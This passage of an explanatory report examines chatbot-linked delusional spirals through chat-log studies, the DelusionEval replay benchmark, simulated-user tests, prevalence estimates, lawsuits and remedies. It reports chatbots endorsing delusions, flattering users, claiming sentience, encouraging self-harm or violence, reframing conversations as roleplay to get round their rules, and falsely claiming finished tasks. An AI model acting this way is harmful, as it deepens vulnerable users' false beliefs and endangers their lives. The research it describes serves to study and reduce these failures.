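
Romantic messages were common too. According to Moore and colleagues' summary of the published version, 15 of the 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot, although one passage in the March preprint puts the number at all 19. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. This pattern would also appear if the chatbot were playing a romantic character, or if the user were replying in kind to a romance already under way.

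A romantic message from either side predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long, and a chatbot's claim of sentience predicted that it would be more than 50% longer. The researchers adjusted for how far through the conversation each message came. Halfway through a 1,000-message conversation, 500 messages always remain, compared with 50 in a 100-message conversation. The result therefore mainly shows that romantic messages are more common in long conversations. Romance may prolong a conversation, a long conversation may become romantic, or a lonely person may want both romance and a long conversation.

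Replies to users in crisis were inconsistent. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots acknowledged their painful feelings in 66.2% of cases. They discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts, chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%.

The main text of the March preprint gives 17% for encouraging violence, but its figure and the later summary both give 33.3%. The 17% may be a mistake, since it matches the rate for discouraging violence. Either way, the percentage depends on very few people. The same researchers later selected excerpts of chatbots encouraging violence for testing, and these came from only four participants.

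### Why the logs can't show cause

The study had no comparison group. To learn whether talk of grand significance contributes to spirals, researchers would need to know how often chatbots say such things to equally heavy users who don't spiral. If the rate for those users were also 35%, it would do little to explain why some people spiral and others don't, but a rate of 2% would give researchers much stronger reason to suspect that such talk contributes.

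Even a large difference wouldn't be conclusive, because people with grand ideas may prompt grand replies. Better evidence would come from a change that users didn't choose, such as an update that made a chatbot less flattering for only some of them. AI companies have the records for such a comparison. Moore and colleagues ask them to share anonymised data with independent researchers, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm.

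The logs also contain no diagnoses and little about the rest of each user's life. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people who said they had been through a spiral. Moore and colleagues say that many of their own participants took part in these interviews and that the accounts supported the logs. This makes it less likely that the users were writing fiction or playing a game.

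The study also doesn't describe the chatbots people use now. GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the chats and GPT-5 for 11.8%, although the researchers couldn't identify the model for nine participants. They found sycophancy and delusional content with GPT-5 too, but didn't have enough data to say whether it was better or worse than GPT-4o.

### Replaying the conversations to newer models

To test newer models, the same group built *DelusionEval*, which it published in August 2026. Moore and colleagues took 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from the logs of 18 participants and had other models write new replies to the users.

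Suppose one excerpt came from the train passenger who thinks delays follow the prime numbers. The test would work like this:

1. The new model receives the passenger's first message in the excerpt and writes a reply.
2. Another model, GPT-5.1, judges whether the reply shows a particular behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion.
3. The researchers discard the reply. They give the new model the original conversation up to the passenger's second message, including what the original chatbot wrote.
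4. The new model replies to that message, and the process continues to the end of the excerpt.

An excerpt with ten user messages produces ten separate replies to judge. The test uses 16 of the 28 message codes, and the researchers chose up to 50 excerpts for each. Four of the codes make up the delusion category: endorsing a delusion, claiming sentience, overstating the chatbot's abilities, and talking about themes such as awakening.

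In the original transcripts, 86.2% of the chatbots' replies showed the delusion-linked behaviour under test. For GPT-5.4, the rate was 15.6%.

### How much of the fall is progress

A large part of that fall comes from how the researchers chose the excerpts. They looked for parts of the conversations where the original chatbot showed the behaviour unusually often, then checked by hand that it was there. This is a reasonable way to test difficult situations, but it guaranteed that the original replies would score badly. Similarly, if someone rolls many dice and rerolls only the sixes, the average of those dice will fall even though the dice haven't changed.

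The researchers also ran the same test on GPT-4o, which produced at least 64% of the original replies in the excerpts, and its rate was 50.3%. So about half of the drop from 86.2% to 15.6% occurs even without a newer model.

A fairer comparison is between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 on the same test, which shows a drop of about 35 percentage points. Given the small number of participants, the drop could plausibly be between 28 and 42 points, but it stays between 33 and 36 when any one participant is left out. GPT-5.1, the judge, comes from the same company as GPT-5.4 and might favour its style. But GPT-4o also comes from that company and did badly, so this bias is unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

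Selection may not be the only reason GPT-4o did better the second time. The researchers used a version from November 2024, but some users may have had a more flattering one. They also accessed it directly, without the company's instructions to the chatbot or the memory of earlier chats that ChatGPT users may have had. For this reason, Moore and colleagues warn that *DelusionEval* may underestimate how often chatbots show these behaviours in real use.

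GPT-5.4's remaining 15.6% is also less alarming than it sounds, because the model endorsed a delusion in only 1.2% of the relevant replies. It used themes such as awakening and consciousness in 41.1%, but a reply can use these themes without agreeing that anything supernatural is happening.

The replayed user can't react to a better reply. If GPT-5.4 told the passenger that the delays were probably random, the passenger might drop the idea, argue, or go back to a chatbot that agreed. In the test, the next message is always the one the user wrote after the original, agreeable reply. The new model is therefore tested on conversations it might have prevented. Its mistakes also don't affect the rest of the conversation, though they would with a real user. The test shows fairly well whether a model will stop agreeing partway through a spiral, but not whether a spiral would have developed with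 that model from the beginning.

### Differences between companies

The table gives the percentage of replies that showed each behaviour, in the excerpts chosen for that behaviour.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims or implies sentience | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 85.4% | 81.1% | 90.8% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, rerun (OpenAI) | 36.7% | 45.4% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
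| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 1.2% | 13.9% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 12.3% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, high reasoning (Alibaba) | 19.8% | 24.2% | 26.2% | 17.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, minimal reasoning (Google) | 32.1% | 50.2% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20, non-reasoning (xAI) | 62.3% | 66.2% | 71.9% | 37.4% |

The models received the same messages from the self-harm excerpts, and GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm about four times as often as the large Qwen model. The figures in the last column are not simply success rates, because not every message calls for discouragement.

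All the models did better than the original transcripts on the harmful behaviours, but they differed widely. Grok 4.20 endorsed delusions about 50 times as often as GPT-5.4. The ranking is less reliable where the gaps are small, because each model answered each message only once and the models ran with different reasoning settings. They also continued conversations written mostly by GPT-4o, whose style may have been closer to some models' usual style than to others'.

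Newer and larger models were not consistently better. The older GPT-4 Turbo had a delusion-linked rate of about 32%, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed romantic interest, friendship or a unique bond with the user in 27.0% of the relevant replies, twice the rate of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

A model can score low for delusion-linked behaviour and still be unsafe. The small Qwen3.5-9B scored about 13%, slightly better than GPT-5.4, but discouraged self-harm in only 5.7% of the relevant replies.

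Having a model reason before it replied made little difference. The large Qwen model's reasoning text suggests one reason is that the model often treated the conversation as creative writing or roleplay, which allowed it to conclude that its reply was within the rules. In one case, a user wanted to travel the world telling people about the chatbot's "inception". The model reasoned that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense but was "alive" within the story. It then told the user that it had been born for this mission.

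A model is sometimes right to treat a conversation as fiction. One participant in the chat-log study began by writing fiction but came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of a character. A model that checks only whether the conversation started as a story would not detect when the user stopped treating it as one.

### What longer conversations do

The main version of *DelusionEval* gives a model at most 20 messages. In a separate experiment, the researchers added up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation and tested GPT-5.4 again.

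Adding 350 messages to the conversation history raised the share of relevant replies in which GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. Longer histories also made the model less likely to discourage violence and more likely to show delusion-linked behaviour.

One explanation is that a longer history contains more bad replies for the model to imitate, so the researchers adjusted for how often the original chatbot had already shown the behaviour. After that adjustment, each extra 100 messages still raised the rate of delusion-linked replies by about 4 percentage points and the rate of romantic or friendly attachment by about 6. It lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4 points and had no clear effect on sycophancy.

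The length of a conversation may therefore itself weaken a model's safeguards. However, the adjustment counted only earlier replies that showed the same behaviour, and a long history also contains the user's messages, a shared vocabulary and perhaps a character for the chatbot to play, all of which could influence the next reply.

The experiment covered conversations of up to 400 messages, while Brooks's log had over 10,000. The rate can't keep rising by 4 percentage points per 100 messages for that long, because it would pass 100% after about 2,100 messages. It might level off soon after 400 messages or continue to rise for thousands. The researchers tested length only with GPT-5.4, so other models may respond differently.

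### Tests with simulated users

Unlike a replayed user, a simulated user can react to what a chatbot says. The paranoia simulation by Dohnány and colleagues shows that two language models can reinforce each other, but a model playing a paranoid person may be much easier to influence than a real paranoid person.

The test by Au Yeung and colleagues uses scripted conversations that move from everyday use towards delusion. It scores whether a chatbot confirms the delusion, assists with something harmful or directs the user to help. Spiral-Bench conversations aren't scripted. In its review of earlier work, *DelusionEval* reports that many models confirmed delusions in the scripted test, and that every model tested with Spiral-Bench reinforced them to some extent.

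*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) includes a matched comparison, which most of this research lacks. It used 30 imaginary users based on 40 reported cases, with two versions of each user. Both versions became increasingly distressed over 16 turns and eventually mentioned self-harm, suicide or harming others, but only one also had a delusion, such as a belief that the chatbot was sentient or that the user had a spiritual mission.

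Some models replied very differently when the user had a delusion. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B confirmed the false belief to some degree in 41% of its replies to these users, and three smaller open-weight models did so in 53% to 61%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 5%.

The weaker models also became worse at helping. In the last four turns, when users talked about harm, OLMo-3-7B directed distressed users to professional or other support in 37.2% of its replies if they had no delusions, but in only 8.3% if they did. Yet when the researchers asked it to assess the user's distress before replying, it recognised the distress about equally well in both groups.

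A model can avoid confirming delusions and still respond poorly. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely confirmed them, but its replies dismissed users' emotions more than GPT-5.5's did. Psychiatrists generally try to acknowledge a patient's fear without agreeing with the belief behind it, because a patient who feels dismissed may stop listening.

The researchers tried several ways of improving the four open-weight models. Asking a model to assess the user's distress before replying did not reduce how often it confirmed delusions. The most effective method had the model check for delusional beliefs and then write itself a recommendation on how to respond. But the weaker models were poor at that check. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the messages from users with delusions, while Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of the messages from distressed users who had no delusions.

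Because the two versions of each user were so similar, the experiment gives good evidence that delusional content changes how these models respond. But it left out persecutory delusions, and its 16-turn conversations were short compared with most reported spirals.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was tested in both *Lost in Delusion* and *DelusionEval*. It did worse in *DelusionEval*, where it endorsed delusions in 11.9% of the relevant replies. This may be because it wrote all its own earlier replies in *Lost in Delusion*, while in *DelusionEval* it took over conversations in which another chatbot had already been agreeing with the user. If so, Haiku is better at staying out of a spiral than at ending one that another chatbot helped create. The tests also differ in their users and scoring, so the comparison is only suggestive.

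Most tests send messages directly to a model, but people usually use an app in which the company adds instructions and features such as memory. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the two in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, and notes that researchers almost never test the apps themselves. The added instructions can change how a model responds. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some ways at responding to users who talked about suicide and self-harm. The company said it had largely dealt with this and some child-safety problems by changing the instructions used on claude.ai. A researcher who tested the models without those instructions might have found problems that claude.ai users no longer encountered.

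### What developers report, and the newest models

In October 2025, OpenAI began publishing results for a test of delusions, psychosis and mania. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says that an update that month, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of OpenAI's own standards. These figures cover emotional distress in general as well as delusions.

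OpenAI built its test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. By November 2025, OpenAI was typically running its tests on very long conversations that contained bad replies from earlier models. *DelusionEval* later used a similar method. Both methods show whether a model can recover from a bad conversation, but they don't measure how often such conversations occur.

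Single-message tests can give much more favourable results. When Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on single requests that clearly involved a risk of suicide or self-harm, it responded appropriately 99.3% of the time. In the *DelusionEval* excerpts, the same model discouraged self-harm in 52.3% of its replies. The figures measure different things, since an appropriate reply doesn't always include discouragement. But a company that relied only on the first test would learn little about how its model responds to a user who has spent hours describing a cosmic purpose for their own death.

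*DelusionEval* came out before the newest models. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as significantly safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in higher-risk scenarios, including some where the danger becomes clear only from the wider conversation. That should help in a spiral, where a single message may look harmless, but the comparison covers many kinds of risk and doesn't give a separate rate for delusions. In a revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

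Anthropic's recent results are also indirect. It found sycophancy "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, compared with Sonnet 4.6. But it also recorded slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had completed a task. ChatGPT made several such claims to Brooks. A model that makes fewer of them should give a user less false evidence, although it could still praise a bad theory.

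The broadest recent test, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, October 2026), covers much more than delusions. It used 48,540 simulated conversations with ten leading models, which avoided the harmful behaviour under test in only 53.1% of evaluations. That figure combines hundreds of measures on subjects including learning, privacy and relationships, and many of the simulated users were trying to draw out a bad reply. Each conversation also had just six turns, too few to show the effects of length that *DelusionEval* found.

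Researchers could get a more direct answer by running *DelusionEval* on the newest models. Its code is public, and researchers who sign a data agreement can get anonymised excerpts. The longer histories are not being released because the personal details in them can't all be reliably removed. Outside researchers can therefore repeat the 20-message test on GPT-6 Astra or Mythos 5.1, but not the experiment on conversation length.

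## How common it is, and how it relates to other psychological harm

Nobody has counted delusional spirals in a whole population. Tests such as *DelusionEval* measure how a chatbot answers someone in a spiral, not how many people are in one. The closest available figures are for other things, and three of them happen to be about 0.07%.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations with Claude. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that a search of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients' records found 38 patients, also 0.07%, whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them. The match is a coincidence, because OpenAI counted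 users, Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, and the Danish researchers counted patients over almost three years.

### What OpenAI counted

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users when OpenAI published its estimates in October 2025. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the rate into people:

800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people a week

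OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The same share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Adding these figures together could count some people twice, because one person can appear in more than one category.

OpenAI warns that its system will produce some false alarms if it is to catch a useful share of real cases. When real cases are this rare, false alarms can easily outnumber them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 160,000 users showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week and the system caught every one. If it also wrongly flagged one in 2,000 of the other users, that would add about 400,000 people, for a total of 560,000.

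The estimate could also be too low. It covers possible emergencies, so it may leave out a user who calmly discusses a false discovery and shows no other symptoms. The system might not have flagged Brooks for much of his three weeks.

Even a perfect count of ChatGPT users with psychosis would not show how many had spiraled, because some would have been ill for years and others would have arrived with a fully formed delusion that ChatGPT did nothing to strengthen. To count spirals, researchers would have to follow users' beliefs over time. To find out how many the chatbot had caused, they would also need to compare those users with similar people who hadn't used one.

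### The background rate of psychosis

Psychosis was common long before chatbots. The World Health Organization estimates that schizophrenia alone affects about one in 300 people. If ChatGPT's users resembled the world's population, about 2.7 million of them would have it, nearly five times OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania together. This difference isn't evidence that ChatGPT protects anyone, because most people with schizophrenia are not in an emergency in any given week, and many of those who are won't tell a chatbot.

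The rate of new cases is a better comparison. A 2019 review of international research by Jongsma and colleagues estimated it at about 27 per 100,000 people a year for all psychotic disorders. At that rate, about 216,000 of 800 million people would develop a psychotic disorder each year, or about 4,000 a week, if chatbots had no effect.

If chatbots raised the rate of new psychosis cases by a tenth, there would be more than 20,000 extra cases a year. That would be a serious public health problem, but nobody could detect it from OpenAI's figure, because the roughly 400 extra people a week would be a tiny share of the 560,000 counted, and the figure doesn't separate new illness from existing illness. The figure is therefore compatible with chatbots causing no psychosis or a great deal of it.

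### Conversations that could distort a user's view of reality

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, studied both the user and what the chatbot did. They had language models rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A conversation counted as severe for "reality distortion potential" if Claude confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information. About 1,140 conversations met that standard.

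In conversations rated moderate or severe, the researchers also looked for signs that the user had adopted the distorted belief, such as acting on it. They found them in 0.048% of all conversations, or about 720. They consider this a lower bound, since a user who acts on a false belief may never come back and mention it.

This is closer to a count of spirals than OpenAI's figure, and some of the conversations clearly were spirals. In one group, users moved from a first suspicion to elaborate stories of surveillance while Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In most groups, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. But the most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling, and a user may be badly wrong about that without believing anything outlandish, for example by becoming convinced that an ex-boyfriend is a narcissist.

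The figures also count conversations rather than people, so someone who opens 40 chats in a week about the same persecution adds 40 to the count, but would add only one by staying in a single long chat. Anthropic's users may also be unusual, since software development made up about 40% of the conversations and rarely involved any distortion. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of some kind, although that figure includes conversations in which users handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude.

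The ratings are less precise than the decimals make them look. On a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe, the model that did the rating came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time. This measure counts confusing moderate with severe as a success, and because the category is so rare, a modest number of such mistakes could change the rate considerably.

Sharma and colleagues also studied a separate set of conversations, on which users had left feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, and found that moderate or severe risks became more common over that period, especially after May 2025. The cause could be the models, a change in who leaves feedback, or users becoming more trusting. Users gave the conversations with these risks a thumbs-up more often than average, which fits the experiments in which people liked moderate flattery.

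### Patients and young adults

The Danish researchers, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, studied people who were already ill. They searched more than 10 million clinical notes, written between September 2022 and June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings. The words appeared in the notes of 126 patients, and two of the researchers judged that 38 of the patients might have come to harm. Delusions were the main problem in 11 cases, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, and eating disorders in five.

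Dividing 38 by all 54,000 patients probably gives too low a rate of harm, because staff weren't routinely asking about chatbots. Aarhus University quotes Østergaard calling the cases "the tip of the iceberg". Dividing 38 by the 126 patients whose notes mention chatbots gives 30%, which is probably too high, since a doctor is more likely to write down chatbot use that seems worrying. The notes also can't show what would have happened to these patients without a chatbot. The American hospital search found 28 cases among 215,712 patients, a rate about five times lower than the Danish 38 in 54,000, but it covered a general medical population and looked only for AI psychosis rather than for any harm.

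Surveys produce far larger numbers. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025. Of the 846 who had used generative AI, 241 scored as being at elevated risk of psychosis on a standard screening questionnaire about odd experiences and the distress they cause. The study did not diagnose any of them.

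| Statement that people agreed with | Low risk (605 people) | Elevated risk (241 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI can reveal that I am a special, unique or powerful person | 8.8% | 28.2% |
| AI has shown me how others are trying to control my actions | 6.1% | 25.3% |
| I have discovered hidden or secret truths about the world through AI | 3.6% | 17.8% |
| AI is at its core an attempt by powerful people to control the world | 14.7% | 30.7% |

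Agreement with these statements is weak evidence of a delusion. The last is a political opinion that many healthy people hold, and someone could agree with the first because a chatbot had helped them value their talents. The screening questionnaire also includes questions about unusual beliefs, so people who score high on it would probably agree more with unusual statements about AI. On this questionnaire, 28% of the sample scored at elevated risk, many times the share who will ever develop a psychotic disorder.

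The survey is more informative about how people use chatbots. Those at elevated risk were no more likely to have tried one, but 22% used one several times a day, compared with 10% of the others. Nearly half regarded it as a therapist, compared with 22% of the low-risk group. So the people who might be most easily harmed are among the heaviest users. Because everyone answered only once, the survey can't show whether odd experiences lead people to use chatbots or chatbots contribute to those experiences.

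### Harms that need no false belief

Delusional spirals are a small part of the research on psychological harm from chatbots. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) sorted 119 papers by topic. Of these, 36 were about dependence on AI, 15 about people relying on chatbots to do their thinking, and seven about AI psychosis. These numbers reflect what researchers have chosen to study, and partly what they can measure. Researchers can ask people about dependence directly in a questionnaire, but delusional spirals are harder to measure this way because a person in one doesn't think their belief is false.

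A person can know that a chatbot is a computer program and still become emotionally dependent on it, even neglecting their friends for it. Estimates of how common this is vary greatly with the definition. In Buck and Maheux's survey, 37% of users considered AI a companion, but OpenAI's figure of 0.15% refers to possible signs of a much more serious attachment that displaces relationships, obligations or well-being.

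*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people as harms that can occur even when a chatbot writes nothing obviously unsafe, and that may come before a more serious crisis. A relative who notices them can't tell from the behaviour alone whether the person is lonely, absorbed in make-believe or convinced they have made a major discovery in physics.

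The death of Sewell Setzer III shows how suicide can involve a chatbot with little or no delusion. Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged in a lawsuit that he had become dependent on the chatbot and withdrawn from the rest of his life. Her account centers on attachment, but she has also said that he believed he could join the character in her world by dying, so a false belief may have contributed. The companies she sued agreed to settle in January 2026, and no court has decided what part the chatbot played.

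Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025. His parents, who are suing OpenAI, say that he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it about suicide. They allege that it discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him harmful information. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and says that it urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The harm his parents allege could have occurred without his believing anything outlandish.

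A chatbot could strengthen a depressed person's conviction that nothing will ever improve, which would fit the formula for a spiral if the conviction is false. But the formula is broad enough to also cover trivial mistakes, such as a false belief about a library's opening hours. In a case like the one the Raines describe, the more urgent failure is that a chatbot helps a suicidal person with their plan or keeps it secret, which is dangerous however accurate the person's beliefs are.

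Violent cases can also differ in whether they involve a delusion. Soelberg seems to have acted on a delusion that ChatGPT had endorsed, but someone who asks a chatbot for help planning an attack may not be delusional. In that case, the fault lies in the chatbot's help and has little to do with whether it agreed with the user's beliefs about the world.

Existing mental illness can also get worse without any delusion. In 27 of the 38 Danish cases, the main problem was something other than delusions. Some patients had used chatbots to count calories, for instance, and others had repeatedly asked for reassurance about obsessive worries. Even true reassurance can harm a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder, because they feel better for a few minutes and then have to ask again.

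The table relates these harms to the three causes researchers most often suspect. Its entries are judgments, because no experiment has measured how much each cause contributes.

| Harm | Needs a false belief? | Validation | Long use | Attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional spiral | Yes | Usually central | Part of the definition | Common but not necessary |
| Emotional dependence | No | Makes the chatbot more rewarding | Usual | The core of the problem |
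| Withdrawal from people | No | May make friends seem harsh | Takes the time directly | Common |
| Suicide and self-harm | No | Harmful if it endorses the plan | Can weaken safeguards | Sometimes |
| Violence | No | Harmful if it confirms a grievance | Not necessary | Sometimes |
| Worsening of another illness | No | Depends on the illness | Common | Sometimes |

Romantic attachment and delusional content often appeared together in the chat logs of affected users, and longer conversation histories made GPT-5.4 respond worse to both delusions and self-harm. Sharma and colleagues found that signs of actual harm, such as regret or acting on a false belief, were more common when the user was strongly attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. Attachment may make people easier to mislead, or people in difficulty may be both more attached and more easily misled.

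### Evidence that chatbots help

*Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of respondents turned to chatbots for support. The higher and lower figures come from different countries and kinds of sample. They show demand rather than benefit, but there is also some evidence of benefit.

*The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* cites what it calls preliminary evidence that Woebot and Wysa, two chatbots designed for mental health, may reduce symptoms of depression and anxiety. Buck and Maheux cite newer evidence that treatments using generative AI work better than a waiting list. This is a weak comparison, because people on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment. Østergaard has said he isn't impressed by the trials so far.

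The results also concern products designed for therapy, sometimes used under a research team's supervision. They provide little evidence about confiding in a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT. The Danish records give a rough indication for that kind of use. The researchers found 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely, and 38 who may have come to harm. These counts don't show how common either outcome is, but it would be wrong to assume that chatbot use by a psychiatric patient is always a bad sign.

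Chatbots could benefit the average user and still severely harm a few. Some of the same features might cause both, since a chatbot that is always available and never critical can comfort an anxious person but also encourage a grandiose one.

### How the law groups these harms

Brooks's suit against OpenAI was one of seven that two advocacy groups, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, announced in November 2025. Four concerned people who had died by suicide, and three came from survivors who said that ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions or a mental health crisis. The plaintiffs attributed all of these harms to the same design, a chatbot built to agree and to keep people talking.

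A month later, 42 attorneys general of US states and territories wrote to Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Their letter lists the deaths of Setzer and Raine, without giving their names, along with the Connecticut killing, domestic violence, poisoning, hospital stays for psychosis and "other delusional spirals". It also mentions chatbots' sexual conversations with children.

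The letter defines a delusional output as one that is "either false or likely to mislead the user", including output that makes the chatbot seem human. This definition is broad enough to include a wrong train time, which would not make anyone delusional. One advantage of the breadth is that "likely to mislead" can cover a chatbot that says only true things but selects them to please the user, which a ban on false statements would miss.

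In October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the states allege ChatGPT wins users' trust by being agreeable, then reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps plan violent attacks. OpenAI replied that it had introduced protections such as parental controls and break reminders, and would work with states on industry-wide policies.

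The states rely mainly on consumer protection law, which forbids a company to mislead the public about a product's safety. New Mexico used the same approach to win $942 million from Meta. The outcome may therefore depend on whether OpenAI told the truth about ChatGPT. A court could penalise OpenAI for misleading the public without deciding whether ChatGPT has ever caused a delusion, so a ruling for either side would be weak evidence about spirals.

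Newsroom America expects OpenAI to argue that the people who came to harm were already in crisis and that ChatGPT's replies are protected speech. The first argument is much stronger for a person with a long history of psychosis than for the Danish man with no such history. In May 2025, the judge in the Setzer case declined to rule, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output is protected speech.

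Other lawsuits have widened the group further. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June 2026. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), from the Florida Attorney General's Office, describes that case as being about deception and concealed risks. The headline of Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) lists hacking alongside harm to children, and the eight states also want courts to restrict AI models that can improve themselves. In November, California accused OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

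### What is lost by treating them as one problem

It makes sense to bring such complaints together because sycophancy is plausibly a cause of several of the harms, and because a company is more likely to answer 42 attorneys general than one family. But combining the harms makes it hard to tell which of them a company has dealt with.

OpenAI tested GPT-5 on difficult conversations chosen to provoke bad replies. The August 2025 version behaved as the company wanted 77% of the time on suicide or self-harm, 50% on emotional reliance, and only 27% on psychosis, mania and similar problems. An average of about 51% would hide how poorly the model handled delusions. The October update scored above 90% on all three.

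Diel and colleagues describe OpenAI's 0.15% figure as covering both suicidal thoughts and delusions, but OpenAI gave it for suicidal planning only. A reader who took it as an estimate of delusions would roughly double the 0.07% that OpenAI gave for psychosis and mania.

Distinguishing delusional spiraling from other psychological harm matters most when choosing remedies. Much of the public argument is about children, and OpenAI's answer to the states stresses its protections for teenagers. Parental controls might have helped the 13-year-old whose psychosis Aquilina described, but Brooks, Torres and Soelberg were all middle-aged. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports the company's statement that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. An average that low could easily include a few users who spend 14 hours a day.

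Crisis hotline referrals have a similar limitation. They are a sensible response to someone who mentions suicide, but they do little for a person who feels better than ever because they think they have broken the world's encryption. Conversely, a chatbot could be accurate about mathematics and still give a suicidal teenager information it should have withheld.

Some remedies for one harm may worsen another. Ending a conversation or making the chatbot much colder might interrupt a spiral, but it could also leave a suicidal person alone during a crisis or greatly distress someone who depends on the chatbot for company.

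### Remedies that suit spirals

A remedy for spirals has to break the loop between a user's growing confidence and the chatbot's agreement. Olisaeloka and colleagues want companies to audit models for sycophancy before release, detect unusually intense use, and prompt those users to take a break or sleep. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues for judging safety by the course of a conversation, which matters because each reply in a spiral may look harmless by itself.

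Break prompts are easy to add, and sleep loss appears in enough of the cases to make them worth trying. They can fail if the chatbot explains them away, as ChatGPT did when Torres reported a message telling him to get help.

A second opinion from a model that hasn't seen the conversation may be more promising, since Gemini rejected Brooks's theory in a fresh chat. A chatbot could offer to send a user's claim to a fresh copy of itself, leaving out the surrounding praise. OpenAI already redirects some sensitive conversations to models it considers safer, but a new model that receives the whole history may keep agreeing with the user as the old one did.

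The 16 changes that the attorneys general demand include a permanent on-screen warning about harmful output. However, banners about sycophancy didn't reduce a chatbot's influence in the experiment that tested them. Another demand is to notify users directly if they have received potentially harmful sycophantic or delusional output. This is closer to the specific corrections that worked for Costello and colleagues, but a notice that said only "some replies may have been misleading" would probably be much less effective.

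Doctors can act without waiting for the companies. Shah and Morrin suggest asking patients which chatbots they use, how often and for what, and how that use affects their work and relationships. Olisaeloka and colleagues would also ask how much the patient trusts the chatbot and whether they use it mostly when sleepless, intoxicated or under stress. They recommend reading parts of the conversation together, agreeing on limits on use, restoring sleep and involving family. If a patient's main problem is loneliness, a strict limit might remove a comfort without replacing it, so the doctor needs to know what the problem is before choosing what to do.
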